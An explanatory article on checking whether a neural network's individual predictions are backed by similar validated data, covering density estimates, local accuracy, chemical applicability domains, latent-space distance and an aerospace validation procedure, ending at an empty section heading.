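# Checking whether a neural network's prediction is backed by similar validated data

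## What it means for a prediction to have validated data behind it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. Training sets those parameters so that the function reproduces the labels of known examples. The trained network then turns new inputs into predictions, such as a diagnosis, a concentration or a fault code. A support check is a second calculation, run alongside the network, that looks for labelled examples similar enough to a new input to count as evidence about its prediction. Those examples are the prediction's *support*. If there are too few, or the network did badly on them, the check flags the prediction as one that shouldn't be relied on without further checking. The idea is older than deep learning. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, trace two of its main criteria to 1992 work by Leonard and colleagues.

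Suppose a pump has two sensors, one for vibration and one for bearing temperature, and a network classifies each pair of readings as healthy or faulty. The operator also has 1,000 validated pairs that the network was not trained on. For each pair, an engineer inspected the pump and recorded whether it was actually healthy or faulty. The network classifies 960 of them correctly, or 96%.

### An output for every input

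The network computes an output for any two sensor values, however unusual. It multiplies the values by weights, adds them up, passes the sums through simple nonlinear functions and repeats this layer by layer. *Fundamental Issues Regarding Uncertainties in Artificial Neural Networks* (Thacker, Twining and colleagues, 2020) states that networks extrapolate, and will generate an output even when no similar training pattern exists.

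A classifier's last step hides the problem further. The usual final function, softmax, takes the exponential of each class's score and divides it by the sum over all classes, so the outputs are positive and add up to one. A physically impossible vibration reading therefore still comes out as some mixture of "healthy" and "faulty", the only two classes available. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls this the closed-set assumption. Training a model on cats and dogs, for example, implicitly assumes that no other classes exist. Valdenegro-Toro also shows a model trained on a sine curve between −π and π, which follows the curve inside that range but departs from it outside, and points out that training sets can have holes in the middle. Checking that each sensor value lies between the lowest and highest seen before is therefore not enough, because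 hot pumps and quiet pumps may both be common even though a hot, quiet pump has never occurred.

The 96% is an average, so it does not help much here. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 validated readings come from cold starts, and that the network gets all ten wrong but 960 of the other 990 right. Its overall accuracy is still 96%, but that figure is no guide to the next cold start. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (Shahbazi and Asudeh, 2022) explains the problem in theoretical terms. Learning theory bounds a model's expected loss over random draws from the distribution that produced its data, but it does not bound the loss on a particular query. *Locus* (Barreto, de Castro and colleagues, 2026) makes the practical point that people often judge a deployed system one decision at a time, and that a few large errors can cause most of the harm.

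### Three questions about the neighbours

"Backed by similar data" can mean several things, and a method that measures one of them may miss the rest:

- Are there known examples near the new input?
- Do the labels of those examples agree with the network's prediction?
- Was the network right on those examples?

A toy example from Shahbazi and Asudeh shows why agreement among the nearest known points supports a prediction only when those points are close. They scatter points of two classes along a diagonal band, train a classifier that scores above 90% on test data, and choose four new points. The first lies deep in the band among neighbours that all carry the same label, and the prediction there looks safe. The second also lies deep in the band, but its neighbours' labels are mixed. The other two lie well off the band. Their nearest known points are far away but agree with one another and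 with the classifier, which is wrong on one of the two and right on the other by luck.

Briesemeister, Rahnenführer and Kohlbacher (2012), in *No Longer Confidential*, a study of regression models in biology, note that measured values can vary widely even in a region with many data points. When they do, counting neighbours makes a prediction seem more reliable than it is. *Reliable machine learning deployment across domains in electrochemical energy storage materials* accordingly describes an audit that separately reports distance, local density and disagreement among neighbours' measured values.

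The difference between validated labels that agree with each other and a network that has predicted them correctly is easier to overlook. Suppose all the validated sensor readings near a new one are labelled "healthy", and the network predicts "healthy" for the new reading. The prediction matches every label, yet the network called half of those validated readings "faulty" because its boundary runs through a region where no real boundary exists. Near a true boundary, the labels may instead be split evenly while the network classifies every reading correctly. Barreto and colleagues illustrate the first kind of failure with a straight line fitted to curved data. In some regions the measured values hardly vary but the line is far from them, which only the model's own errors reveal.

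The natural summary of those errors is local accuracy, the share of nearby labelled examples that the model predicted correctly. Suppose the pump produces three new readings. Input A has 40 validated readings nearby, and the network predicted 38 of them correctly, so its local accuracy is 95%. Input B has one, predicted correctly, which gives 100%. Input C has none, so its local accuracy is undefined. Raw local accuracy therefore ranks B above A, even though B has only one reading behind it. A lower confidence bound would reverse that order because it accounts for the number of readings, as any usable check has to.

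### Training data and validation data

The forty readings around A count as evidence because the network did not train on them. Training adjusts the network's parameters to fit the training examples, so success on those examples is partly a result of the fitting. In *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition*, Hjort (1986) calls the error rate on the training set the "apparent" error rate. It tends to be too low because the same data are used to build and evaluate the classifier.

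According to *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), deep learning typically reaches 95 to 100% accuracy on training data even when test accuracy is much lower, often between 50 and 80%. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) replaced the training labels of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones and trained 20 networks from different random starting points. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. On new images their accuracy stayed near chance, while their predictions grew more confident and differed more from one network to the next. Local accuracy computed from training neighbours would have been nearly 100% around every new image. Ordinary networks do much better on new images because real labels are related to what the images show, but the experiment shows that a network can be right on all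 the training points near an input and still have no predictive ability.

Training data can show whether a prediction has similar examples nearby, but their density shows where the network had examples to learn from, while the density of validation data shows where someone has checked its predictions. If a random split produced both sets, the two densities have the same shape and differ only in counts. If the validation data came from another site or year, the shapes can differ too, and a region may contain many training examples even though nobody has tested the network there. Agreement with training labels is weaker evidence than agreement with validation labels because, although both kinds of label are equally accurate, the network's agreement with training labels is partly a result of having been trained on them.

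Labelled data held back for validation cannot be used to train the model. *MACEst* (2021), a method for attaching confidence to individual predictions, needs four separate sets of labelled data: one to train the model, one in which to look for neighbours, one to tune the confidence estimate and one for the final test. Cross-validation reduces the need to hold data back. In the leave-one-out version that Hjort describes, one removes a single example, rebuilds the classifier from the rest, tests it on the missing example, and repeats this for every example. Each example is therefore tested by a classifier that was not trained on it. However, that classifier differs slightly from the one in use, and retraining a large network thousands of times for this purpose is impractical.

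Perhaps for these reasons, many published methods use training data anyway. Schulam and Saria's two criteria are that the training data contains similar samples (the *density criterion*) and that the model has small error on them (the *local fit criterion*). Shahbazi and Asudeh also measure neighbourhoods in the training set. Briesemeister and colleagues accept errors from either the training fit or cross-validation. *Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN* (2018) describes techniques that choose, for each new input, whichever of several classifiers did best on nearby samples. Those samples can come from either training or validation data.

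In weather forecasting, *Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning* (2024) flags a prediction when the average error on its training neighbours reaches twice the 90th percentile of all training errors. The typical errors of the flagged forecasts were 0.6 to 1.5 times greater than average, so the training errors did help identify less accurate forecasts. Because the threshold is relative, it still works if training errors understate real errors by the same proportion everywhere. It would fail on a network that had memorised its data, because all the training errors would be too close to zero to distinguish reliable predictions from unreliable ones.

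### Feature space and distance

Deciding whether data is "nearby" requires coordinates and a way to measure distance. The coordinates make up the *feature space*. For the pump, they can simply be the two sensor values. But if one plots degrees Celsius against millimetres per second, a difference of five degrees counts as much as a difference of five millimetres per second, even though the first may come from a warm afternoon and the second from a failing bearing. The usual solution is to standardise the values by subtracting each sensor's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The distance between two readings is then the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance in those standardised units.

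Standardising ignores the way sensors move together. If vibration and temperature both rise with load, a hot and quiet reading is odder than its separate values suggest. Hjort gives a distance that allows for this,

d(y, z) = √[(y − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − z)],

where Σ is an estimate of the covariance matrix, the table of how much each coordinate varies and how it varies with the others. Steps along the usual trend become short and steps across it become long.

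For images or text, distances between raw coordinates are of little use, since shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes nearly every number in it but not what it shows. The alternative is to measure distance between the network's internal activations, the values it computes on the way to its output. Barreto and colleagues recommend standardised inputs for tabular data and, for high-dimensional inputs, an embedding such as the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. Embeddings help because, as Schulam and Saria explain, two inputs that are far apart in Euclidean distance may be close in the representation the model uses. But if the network has learned to discard the detail that makes a new input unusual, that input's activations will be close to those of familiar inputs, and it will appear well supported.

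### Three density estimates

Once a feature space is chosen, a density estimate measures how densely the known examples are packed around a point. Here, n is the number of known examples and d is the number of coordinates, so d = 2 for the pump.

The **histogram** lays a grid over the feature space. If a cell of volume v contains c examples, the estimate anywhere in that cell is

f(x) = c / (n v).

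With standardised sensors and square cells half a unit wide, each cell has area v = 0.25. If "nearby" means "in the same cell", the density is 40 / (1,000 × 0.25) = 0.16 at A, 0.004 at B and zero at C. The method is quick and easy to audit, but when a reading falls just inside a cell's edge, examples just across that edge are not counted.

The **kernel density estimate** removes the edges. It places a small bump K on every known example xᵢ and adds up the heights of the bumps at x:

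f(x) = [1 / (n hᵈ)] Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h).

K is often a bell curve with total volume one, and the bandwidth h sets its width. A small h makes the estimate spiky, falling almost to zero between examples, while a large h shows support in places that have none. Hjort identifies another weakness, which is that the estimate uses the same h everywhere, although narrow bumps would be better where data are dense and wide ones where they are sparse.

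The **k-nearest-neighbour estimate** adapts by itself. One fixes a number k, measures the distance r from x to the k-th closest known example, and computes

f(x) = k / (n V rᵈ),

where V is the volume of a ball of radius one in d dimensions, which equals π when d = 2. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) notes that this amounts to a kernel estimate with a flat bump whose bandwidth is the distance r. Very small values of k are unreliable. By Hjort's approximation the estimate overshoots on average by a factor of k/(k − 1), about 11% for k = 10 and a full doubling for k = 2. For the estimate to converge on the true density as data accumulate, k has to grow, but more slowly than n.

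Here are the pump's numbers side by side, with k = 10 and suitable invented distances.

| | Input A | Input B | Input C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated readings in the cell | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted correctly | 38 | 1 | none to count |
| Local accuracy | 95% | 100% | undefined |
| Histogram density | 0.16 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Distance to tenth-nearest reading | 0.14 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour density | 0.16 | 0.004 | 0.0005 |

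The two density estimates agree on A and B. At C the histogram gives zero, but the nearest-neighbour formula gives a nonzero density because there are always ten nearest neighbours, however far away they are. Local accuracy computed over the ten nearest readings has the same problem. It will give a respectable-looking percentage for C based on readings up to two and a half standard deviations away.

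### From a score to a flag

Density, cell count and neighbour distance are all *support scores*, which measure how much support an input has. Flagging an input also requires a threshold, because a density of 0.004 can't be judged low on its own. One way to interpret a score is to rank it against the scores of the known points. Shahbazi and Asudeh give an example with ten data points and k = 2. The new point's second-nearest neighbour is 0.286 away, and nine of the ten known points are closer than that to their own second-nearest neighbours, so the new point ranks at 0.9. The user expects about 20% of the data to be outliers, give or take 10 percentage points, so the boundary is around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The new point is one standard deviation above the boundary, so under a normal distribution the probability that it is an outlier is 0.84.

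Other methods directly define which predictions count as backed by validated data. *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain* deals with models that predict a molecule's properties from its structure. Such a model's *applicability domain* is the region of inputs where chemists expect its measured performance to hold. The method gives every training molecule its own distance threshold, and a new molecule is inside the domain if it falls within the threshold of at least one of them. Barreto and colleagues instead let the user set the largest tolerable error, and their method accepts a prediction only if an estimated upper limit on its error is below that. They estimate this limit using a *calibration set*, which is labelled data held out for the purpose.

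The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates bad cases from good ones. It is the chance that the score ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose the network is wrong on three new readings, with 1, 2 and 30 validated neighbours, and right on four others, with 5, 12, 40 and 45. Fewer neighbours should mean more risk. Of the twelve possible pairs of one wrong and one right prediction, ten are in the right order, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. A bad case here is a wrong prediction, but in many papers it is an input from a foreign data set, which tests whether the score detects novelty rather than error.

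AUROC does not use a fixed threshold, so it cannot show how many inputs a check would flag in practice. The acceptance rate measures the share of inputs that the check does not flag. If the operator requires at least ten validated neighbours, the check accepts four of the seven readings (57%), and one of those four predictions is wrong, compared with three of seven when it accepts everything. Requiring at least 35 neighbours leaves no errors among the accepted predictions, but the check then accepts only two readings, and an engineer has to look at the other five.

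## Density estimates for an oil pipeline, molecules and materials

By the early 1990s, engineers were training neural networks to monitor industrial equipment, including pipelines that carry oil, water and gas together. Such systems can be difficult to model from first principles, but *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995) argues that a statistical approach is feasible with enough labelled data. Showing that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use was harder. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, calls this difficulty one of the key factors limiting industrial use and identifies inputs unlike the training data as an important potential source of errors.

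Bishop estimated the density of the training inputs and used it to judge how novel each new input was. He then studied how novelty related to the reliability of the network's outputs, using the pipeline as a test application. The check needs only the new reading, so an operator can run it before anyone knows the true flow.

There is a mathematical reason to expect larger errors at low density. Networks that predict a quantity usually learn by minimising the average squared error. With plenty of data, that average splits into two parts:

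average squared error = ∫ [y(x) − m(x)]² p(x) dx + ∫ s²(x) p(x) dx.

Here y(x) is the network's prediction at input x, m(x) is the true average of the measured quantity there, s²(x) is the variance of the measurements around that average, and p(x) is the density of the training inputs. The first part multiplies the network's squared mistakes by p(x), so mistakes add little to the total where training inputs are rare. If the predictions are off by 10 units in a region that holds 0.1% of the data, they add only 0.1 to the average squared error, about as much as an error of 0.3 units everywhere, so training will do little to correct them.

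Density gives no information about the second part, which can be large even in the middle of the data. Low density also doesn't guarantee a large error, since a network can extrapolate correctly when the relationship continues in the same way.

A simple threshold for flagging is a low percentile of the densities at held-out readings from normal operation. With the first percentile, the check flags about 1% of normal readings. Measuring the share of bad predictions it catches requires labelled examples.

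In 1992, Leonard, Kramer and Ungar built a density estimate into a neural network. Their validity index network uses radial hidden units. Each unit has a centre in the feature space, and its response falls off with distance from that centre like a bell curve. The network combines these responses into a prediction, but it also stores the density of training data around each unit. For a new input, it averages the stored densities, giving more weight to the units that respond more strongly. If a pump reading produces a response of 0.9 from a unit where the density is 0.16, and 0.1 from a unit where it is 0.02, the weighted average is 0.146. When no unit responds strongly, the input lies outside all the regions the units cover, and the network is extrapolating. The network also records the errors around each unit and uses them to compute a confidence interval for the prediction.

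This works because a radial unit responds only to inputs near its centre. Most networks today use units whose response keeps growing in one direction, so a strong response does not mean that any training example is close. These networks need a separate calculation of how well the training data supports a prediction.

### The applicability domain in chemistry

Chemists met the same problem with models called QSARs (quantitative structure–activity relationships), which predict a property such as toxicity from a molecule's structure. A company may want to submit such a prediction to a regulator instead of a laboratory test. The regulator then has to decide whether the model's past performance is relevant to this substance. A model that is accurate for simple alcohols may be useless for a compound containing boron.

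In November 2004, committees of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, agreed on principles for validating QSARs for regulatory use. Guidance followed in 2007, and various regulations have since allowed the use of such models (OECD, 2023). Under the principles, a model should have a defined property to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined applicability domain, measures of how well it fits and predicts, and, if possible, a mechanistic explanation. The OECD included the applicability domain because QSARs are simplified models, so each can be reliable only for certain types of structure, physicochemical property and mechanism. It also recommended further work on how to define a domain, so this principle was adopted before there was an agreed way to apply it.

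The requirement is law in the European Union. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, allows a QSAR result to replace a test only if the substance falls within the model's applicability domain, according to REACH Online's *Qualitative or Quantitative structure-activity relationship ((Q)SAR)*. The model must also have established scientific validity, and the result must be adequate for its purpose and properly documented.

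A common measure of the domain is the distance to the nearest training molecule. *A hybrid framework for improving uncertainty quantification in deep learning-based QSAR regression* computes this distance from molecular fingerprints, which encode the fragments that a molecule contains. The Tanimoto distance between two fingerprints is one minus the fraction of the molecules' distinct fragments that both contain. If one molecule has 40 fragments, another has 50 and they share 30, they have 60 distinct fragments between them and the distance is 1 − 30/60 = 0.5.

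The result depends heavily on which features go into the fingerprint. Two molecules can share most of their fragments and still differ in the fragment that makes one of them toxic. The review *Big-Data Science in Porous Materials* (2020) warns that researchers should choose both the features and the distance measure carefully. It adds that distances between input features do not suit models that learn their own representation, such as deep networks.

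### Distance inside the network

Heather Kulik's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology addressed this by measuring distance after the network had processed the features, so features that the network has learned to ignore barely affect the distance. In *A quantitative uncertainty metric controls error in neural network-driven chemical discovery*, Janet, Duan and colleagues (2019) used the activations of the last hidden layer, which they call the latent space.

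Their main test concerned metal complexes, molecules in which groups called ligands surround a metal atom such as iron. The network predicted the energy difference between two magnetic states of each complex. It was trained on 1,901 values from quantum-mechanical calculations. For the test set, the group deliberately chose 116 complexes unlike the training data, all of which other chemists had made and characterised in the laboratory. Some had elements or ligand shapes that the network had never seen. The mean error rose from 1.5 kcal/mol on the training data to 8.6 on the new complexes. About a fifth of the new predictions were as accurate as the training average, but a tenth were off by more than 20 kcal/mol.

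A distance in latent space has no natural unit, so a chemist cannot tell from a value of 25 whether the prediction is accurate enough to use. Janet and colleagues converted it into an expected error. They assumed that errors at latent distance d follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

σ²(d) = σ₁² + d σ₂².

The constant σ₁ sets the error expected at zero distance, and σ₂ sets how fast it grows with distance. Janet and colleagues fitted both by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that made the observed errors most probable for 20 of the test complexes with known energies. Their supplement gives σ₁ as practically zero and σ₂ as 3.20. A distance of 25 then corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.20 × √25 = 16 kcal/mol, and quadrupling the distance doubles the expected error. When they repeated the fit on other random sets of 20, σ₂ ranged from 2.95 to 4.16, so the expected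 errors could shift by about a third depending on which complexes they used.

They compared this with two common alternatives. The first was an ensemble of ten networks trained on different parts of the data, with uncertainty measured by how much their predictions disagree. The second was Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network 100 times, each time switching off a random selection of its units, and measures the spread of the outputs. Both methods rely on predictions varying more where there is little data, instead of checking directly for similar examples. Predictions do not always vary this way. Janet and colleagues point out that strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, can make all the networks in an ensemble agree far from the data. *Uncertainty Quantification for In Silico Chemistry*, a review, calls dropout-based estimates heuristic and also warns about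 overconfidence.

On the 116 complexes, 77% of the errors were within one standard deviation as estimated from latent distance, and 8% were beyond two. If the errors were normally distributed and the estimates exact, those figures would be 68% and 5%. For the ensemble, 44% were within one standard deviation and 23% were beyond two. Dropout did worse, with 37% within one and 34% beyond two. For one iron complex, the network's prediction was wrong by 33 kcal/mol, but the ensemble's standard deviation was only 4.3, compared with 17.2 from latent distance.

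The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ensemble. The latent-distance estimate had two constants fitted to errors on this kind of complex, including 20 from the test set, while the ensemble's spread had no such adjustment. Multiplying that spread by a suitable constant would have brought more errors within one standard deviation, but it would not have changed which predictions looked riskiest. The methods were closer at identifying risky predictions, and their estimates all correlated about equally well with the actual errors. Removing the ten complexes that were least reliable by latent distance lowered the mean error from 8.55 to 7.73 kcal/mol, while removing the ensemble's ten lowered it to 7.61 and dropout's ten to 7.57. Latent distance was better for choosing complexes to add to the training data. Adding its ten lowered the mean error on the rest to 7.10 kcal/mol, compared with 7.56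 for the ensemble's ten.

A larger test favoured latent distance much more clearly. The group trained a network on 6,614 small organic molecules from the standard QM9 collection and tested it on the other 127,217, where its mean error was 6.8 kcal/mol. They then counted how many predictions each method could accept before the mean error of the accepted ones passed 3.5 kcal/mol. Latent distance accepted 4,299, the ensemble 74 and ordinary feature distance two. The last two figures are sensitive to a few bad predictions near the top of the ranking, and even 4,299 is only 3.4% of the test molecules. However, the ranking does not depend on fitted constants, so calibration does not explain latent distance's advantage.

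Latent distance can also miss a serious error. For a manganese complex with four water ligands, the network was wrong by 32 kcal/mol although the expected error was only 9.4, and the ensemble and dropout indicated even less uncertainty. Counting neighbours in this data can also be misleading, because the ten nearest entries may represent just a few different complexes. The 1,901 training values come from only 564 distinct structures, many of them calculated several times with different settings.

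*A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (2026) applies the idea to large pretrained models of the forces between atoms. Whether this works better than ensembles is still unsettled. *ElemeNet* (2026) cites a study of similar models in which methods using a single network did not consistently outperform ensembles.

### A cutoff based on the error of a naive model

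Janet and colleagues left users to decide how large an expected error they could accept. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed an automatic rule for models that predict the properties of materials. Schultz, Wang and colleagues went back to input features and used a kernel density estimate. They preferred it to a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the data, because the hull of points arranged in a circle includes the empty middle. They also rejected simple distances, which can treat a point near one stray example much like a point near hundreds.

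The method first standardises the features and places a kernel on every training example. The kernel has a finite width, so the density is exactly zero for an input out of reach of all the training data. The dissimilarity score compares the density at a new input with the highest density at any training example:

d = 1 − density(x) / highest training density.

The value d runs from 0 where the density is highest to 1 where the density is zero. Suppose the pump's highest density is 0.32. An input with density 0.16 then has d = 0.5, one with density 0.004 has d = 0.99, and one outside the range of every kernel has d = 1.

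Schultz and colleagues then define failure by comparing the model with a naive one that always predicts the average of the training labels. For a single prediction, they divide the absolute error by the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of the labels from their mean. If steel strengths deviate from their mean by 200 megapascals on average, a prediction off by 150 scores 0.75 and counts as in domain, while one off by 250 scores 1.25 and counts as out of domain. For groups of predictions, they divide the root-mean-square error by the standard deviation of the labels. In both cases the limit is 1, the typical score of the naive model.

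This requires held-out examples on which the model does badly. A random split produces few of them, because every held-out example resembles something in the training set. So Schultz and colleagues also sort the data into two or three clusters, leave out one cluster at a time and train on the others. They repeat this on resampled versions of the clusters. The left-out examples differ from the training data in roughly the way a new class of material would.

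Finally, the method picks the cutoff. Each held-out example now has a score d and a label, in domain or out of domain. For any cutoff, precision is the share of accepted predictions that are truly in domain, and recall is the share of in-domain predictions that the check accepts. The method chooses the cutoff with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

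F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit a user who needs reliable predictions. In a test on impurities in metals, where chemical knowledge defined the domain, the best F1 was 0.71, with 64% precision and 80% recall. A stricter cutoff of 0.45 raised precision to 95% but kept only 20% of the good cases, and F1 fell to 0.33. A cautious user would probably still choose the stricter cutoff, and the method lets them set a minimum precision instead of maximising F1.

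Schultz and colleagues tested the method on four collections of materials data and one synthetic function. They used four types of model: random forests, which average many decision trees, and bagged versions of support vector regression, linear regression and neural networks. Bagging trains many copies of a model on resampled data and averages their predictions. The table below shows the results when single errors define the domain. The acceptance rate can be calculated from the other three columns.

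| Data | Examples | In domain before the check | Precision | Recall | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity diffusion in metals | 408 | 53% | 85% | 86% | about 54% |
| Embrittlement of reactor steel | 2,049 | 65% | 88% | 91% | about 67% |
| Synthetic function | generated | 71% | 98% | 89% | about 64% |
| Strength of steel | 312 | 49% | 64% | 80% | about 61% |
| Superconducting temperature | 6,252 | 57% | 57% | 100% | 100% |

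The check clearly helps on the first three. On steel strength, more than a third of the accepted predictions are still worse than guessing the average. On superconductors, the largest collection of real data, the chosen cutoff accepts every prediction, so the check has no effect. The score still ranks those predictions better than chance, and a stricter cutoff would remove some of the bad ones.

For all five neural-network models in the table, the chosen cutoff rounded to 1.00. The density estimate therefore worked almost as a yes-or-no check for any training data near the new input. The difference between a few nearby examples and none mattered more than differences in density among well-covered regions.

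Results look much better for groups of predictions. When Schultz and colleagues sorted predictions by d into ten bins and classified each bin by its overall error, the neural networks reached an F1 of 1.00 on all five collections. Averaging evens out the luck in individual errors, so some of the improvement is real. But the cutoff has to separate only ten points, and Schultz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing it to maximise F1 on those same bins can overfit. The table of single errors is more relevant to an operator who has to accept or reject one prediction at a time.

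Density was less useful for predicting whether a model's own error bars were trustworthy. The neural networks' F1 scores on that test ranged from 0.36 for steel strength to 1.00 for reactor steel.

The naive limit is also lenient, because being in domain means only that the model does better than guessing the average. Schultz and colleagues tried stricter limits on the synthetic function with a random forest. When they lowered the limit from 1 to 0.25, precision was 97% and recall was 73%, but at 0.01 precision fell to 19%. Density could separate useful predictions from useless ones but could not identify the extremely accurate ones.

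In another experiment, they shuffled the labels so that the model had nothing to learn. The inputs were unchanged, so a density estimate would still have shown plenty of support. The failure was visible in the held-out errors, which were worse than the naive model's at every density, and no cutoff could separate good predictions from bad. The method therefore uses validation errors as well as training density, but it uses the errors only to set one cutoff for the whole feature space. If a model fails in a single well-populated region, the check will still accept its predictions there.

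Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues (2024) applied the method to 33 materials properties in *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance*. When grouped prediction errors defined the domain, the method classified more than 80% of cases correctly for 30 of the 33 properties, and more than 90% for 20 of them. These results show that the method works widely in materials science, but they don't show whether it works for neural networks, because all the models were random forests.

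They also used it to search for catalysts among 19 million possible perovskites, a family of crystals. The check rejected about half of the stability predictions as out of domain, meaning that the model had too little similar data to support them. This reduced the number of materials that passed the stability test from 1,353,383 to 836,386. A later stage used a model of thermal expansion trained on 137 examples, and only 177 of the 12,530 remaining candidates fell within its domain. The check can therefore reject most candidates when the data set is small. Nobody measured the rejected materials, so it is unknown how many of them were good candidates.

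### Correlated features

Even after standardising, several features may measure nearly the same property. Materials models often describe an element by its atomic radius, weight, electronegativity and many related properties. If ten features are near-copies of one another, a difference in the property they share counts ten times instead of once in the squared distance, which has the same effect as making that difference √10, or about 3.2, times as large. The kernel density of Schultz and colleagues has this weakness too, because it uses one bandwidth for all the standardised features.

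Askanazi and Grinberg (2024), in *Analysis of machine learning prediction reliability based on sampling distance evaluation with feature decorrelation*, addressed the problem with Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation. This procedure takes the features in order and subtracts from each one whatever the earlier features already predict. Suppose the pump's standardised vibration v and temperature t have a correlation of 0.8. Vibration stays as it is, and temperature becomes

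t′ = (t − 0.8 v) / 0.6,

where dividing by 0.6 restores the standard deviation to one.

In one reading, both sensors are one standard deviation above average. In another, vibration is one standard deviation above and temperature is one below. Before decorrelation, both readings are 1.41 from the average reading. Afterwards, the first is 1.05 away, because a loud pump is normally hot as well, and the second is 3.16 away, because a loud, cool pump is unusual. In this example, these distances equal the covariance-adjusted distances that Hjort describes.

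Askanazi and Grinberg found that combining decorrelated distance with the density of nearby training data separated accurate from inaccurate predictions better than the average distance to the nearest one to ten neighbours in the original features. They used support vector regressions on small data sets, so the result may not carry over to neural networks. Plain neighbour distance also lacks both the decorrelation and the same density term, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

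Decorrelation does not identify which features matter. A feature that is unrelated to the predicted property and uncorrelated with the other features counts as much after the procedure as before. Rescaling can make matters worse when one feature is almost a copy of another, because what remains after the subtraction may be mostly measurement noise, which is then enlarged to the same scale as the other features. Schultz and colleagues limited the problem by selecting features before estimating the density, usually 15 to 25 for the materials data. In a test with up to 1,000 features, F1 was about 0.09 higher with 25 or 50 features than with larger sets. Latent distance makes a similar selection automatically, provided the network has learned to ignore irrelevant features.

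## Histogram cells and activation patterns in industrial models

An aircraft maker must convince a safety authority before it can replace some of its structural calculations with a neural network. *Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-step validation procedure for this purpose. The procedure grew out of a collaboration between Airbus and the Technical University of Madrid. One step divides the input space into cells and compares the test data with the training data in each cell.

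The main example is a network that predicts how close a section of fuselage is to failing. For each of six failure modes, such as buckling, it outputs a reserve factor between 0 (extreme risk) and 5 (very low risk). The 26 input features describe the loads on the section, the manoeuvre that causes them and the section's position. The position consists of a frame, which gives the location along the fuselage, and a stringer, one of the long stiffeners spaced around it.

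### Voxels in the Airbus procedure

A full histogram would split every load into intervals, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. Lacasa and colleagues therefore build cells, which they call voxels, from the categorical features only. All training examples with the same combination of categorical values share a voxel. If frame and stringer were the only categorical features, 20 frames and 40 stringers would give 800 voxels, which is about the number in their example. The loads can still vary widely within a voxel, so two examples that share one are not necessarily similar.

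The first check compares how the training and test examples are spread over the voxels. A test example whose combination of categories never occurs in the training data goes into an extra "residual" voxel. If that voxel holds more than 5% of the test examples, the engineers reject the split between training and test data. Otherwise they compare the two distributions with a chi-squared test, and if the p-value is below 0.05, they look for voxels with too few training examples. This test is very strict because, with about a million test examples, even trivial differences become statistically significant.

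For each test example, the second check finds the nearest training example in the same voxel and compares the distance between them with the shortest distances among the voxel's training examples. Suppose that in one voxel the 2.5th percentile of those shortest distances is 0.1 and the 97.5th is 0.6. A test example 0.3 from its nearest training example is valid, one at 0.9 is isolated, and one at 0.02 is too close.

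An isolated example is farther from the training data than almost any training example is from its nearest neighbour. It may lie in the middle of the data, where the network has to interpolate across an unusually wide gap. An example that is too close is nearly a copy of a training example, so a network that had memorised its training data could predict it well. Lacasa and colleagues call this "p-hacking", because many such examples would make the test error misleadingly low.

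Only the upper limit matters for a new input in service, because being very close to a training example makes a case a poor test of the network but gives no reason to distrust the prediction. Lacasa and colleagues use the method only to judge the test set, although the upper limit could be used unchanged to flag new inputs.

They consider the split adequate if at least 95% of the test examples are valid, and their example passes. The two percentiles always exclude 5% of the training examples, so about 95% of a test set drawn at random from the same source should also be valid. Passing therefore shows mainly that the test and training data have the same distribution. Both could still differ from the loads that aircraft will meet in service.

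When a voxel has too little data, the best remedy is to run more simulations or wind-tunnel experiments. If that costs too much, Lacasa and colleagues suggest data augmentation, which makes modified copies of existing examples. For example, if a load of 0.12 has a 95% uncertainty range from 0.09 to 0.15, they draw several values from that range and pair them with values drawn in a similar way for the output. They also use the examples in the residual voxel to create the missing voxels in the training set, so those examples can no longer serve as independent tests.

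Augmentation raises the count in a voxel without adding new measurements, and Lacasa and colleagues acknowledge that it does not necessarily improve coverage. It can also distort the distance check because copies lie close to their originals. This lowers the 97.5th percentile, so a test example that was valid before augmentation may now count as isolated.

The network performs very well overall, and for one failure mode its predictions explain 99.9% of the variation in the reserve factor across the test set. But very large errors are more common than they would be in a normal distribution, and some dangerously underestimate the risk of failure. Errors are also much more scattered for four of the stringers than for the rest. The voxel check can't detect these problems because it uses only the inputs. A million test examples spread over 800 voxels would average 1,250 per voxel, enough to calculate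 a separate error for most voxels.

The procedure includes three definitions of the applicability domain for new inputs, but no test results for any of them. The domain can be defined as the inputs whose features each lie within their training range, the inputs within the convex hull of the training data, or the inputs for which a second classifier predicts a tolerable error.

The procedure also attaches an error range to each prediction. It computes one range from all the errors and others from errors at similar loads or similar outputs, then takes their overlap as the most conservative choice. This is a mistake because the overlap lies within every separate range, so it can't contain the true value more often than any of them does. The widest range is a more conservative choice.

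### Stored on-off patterns

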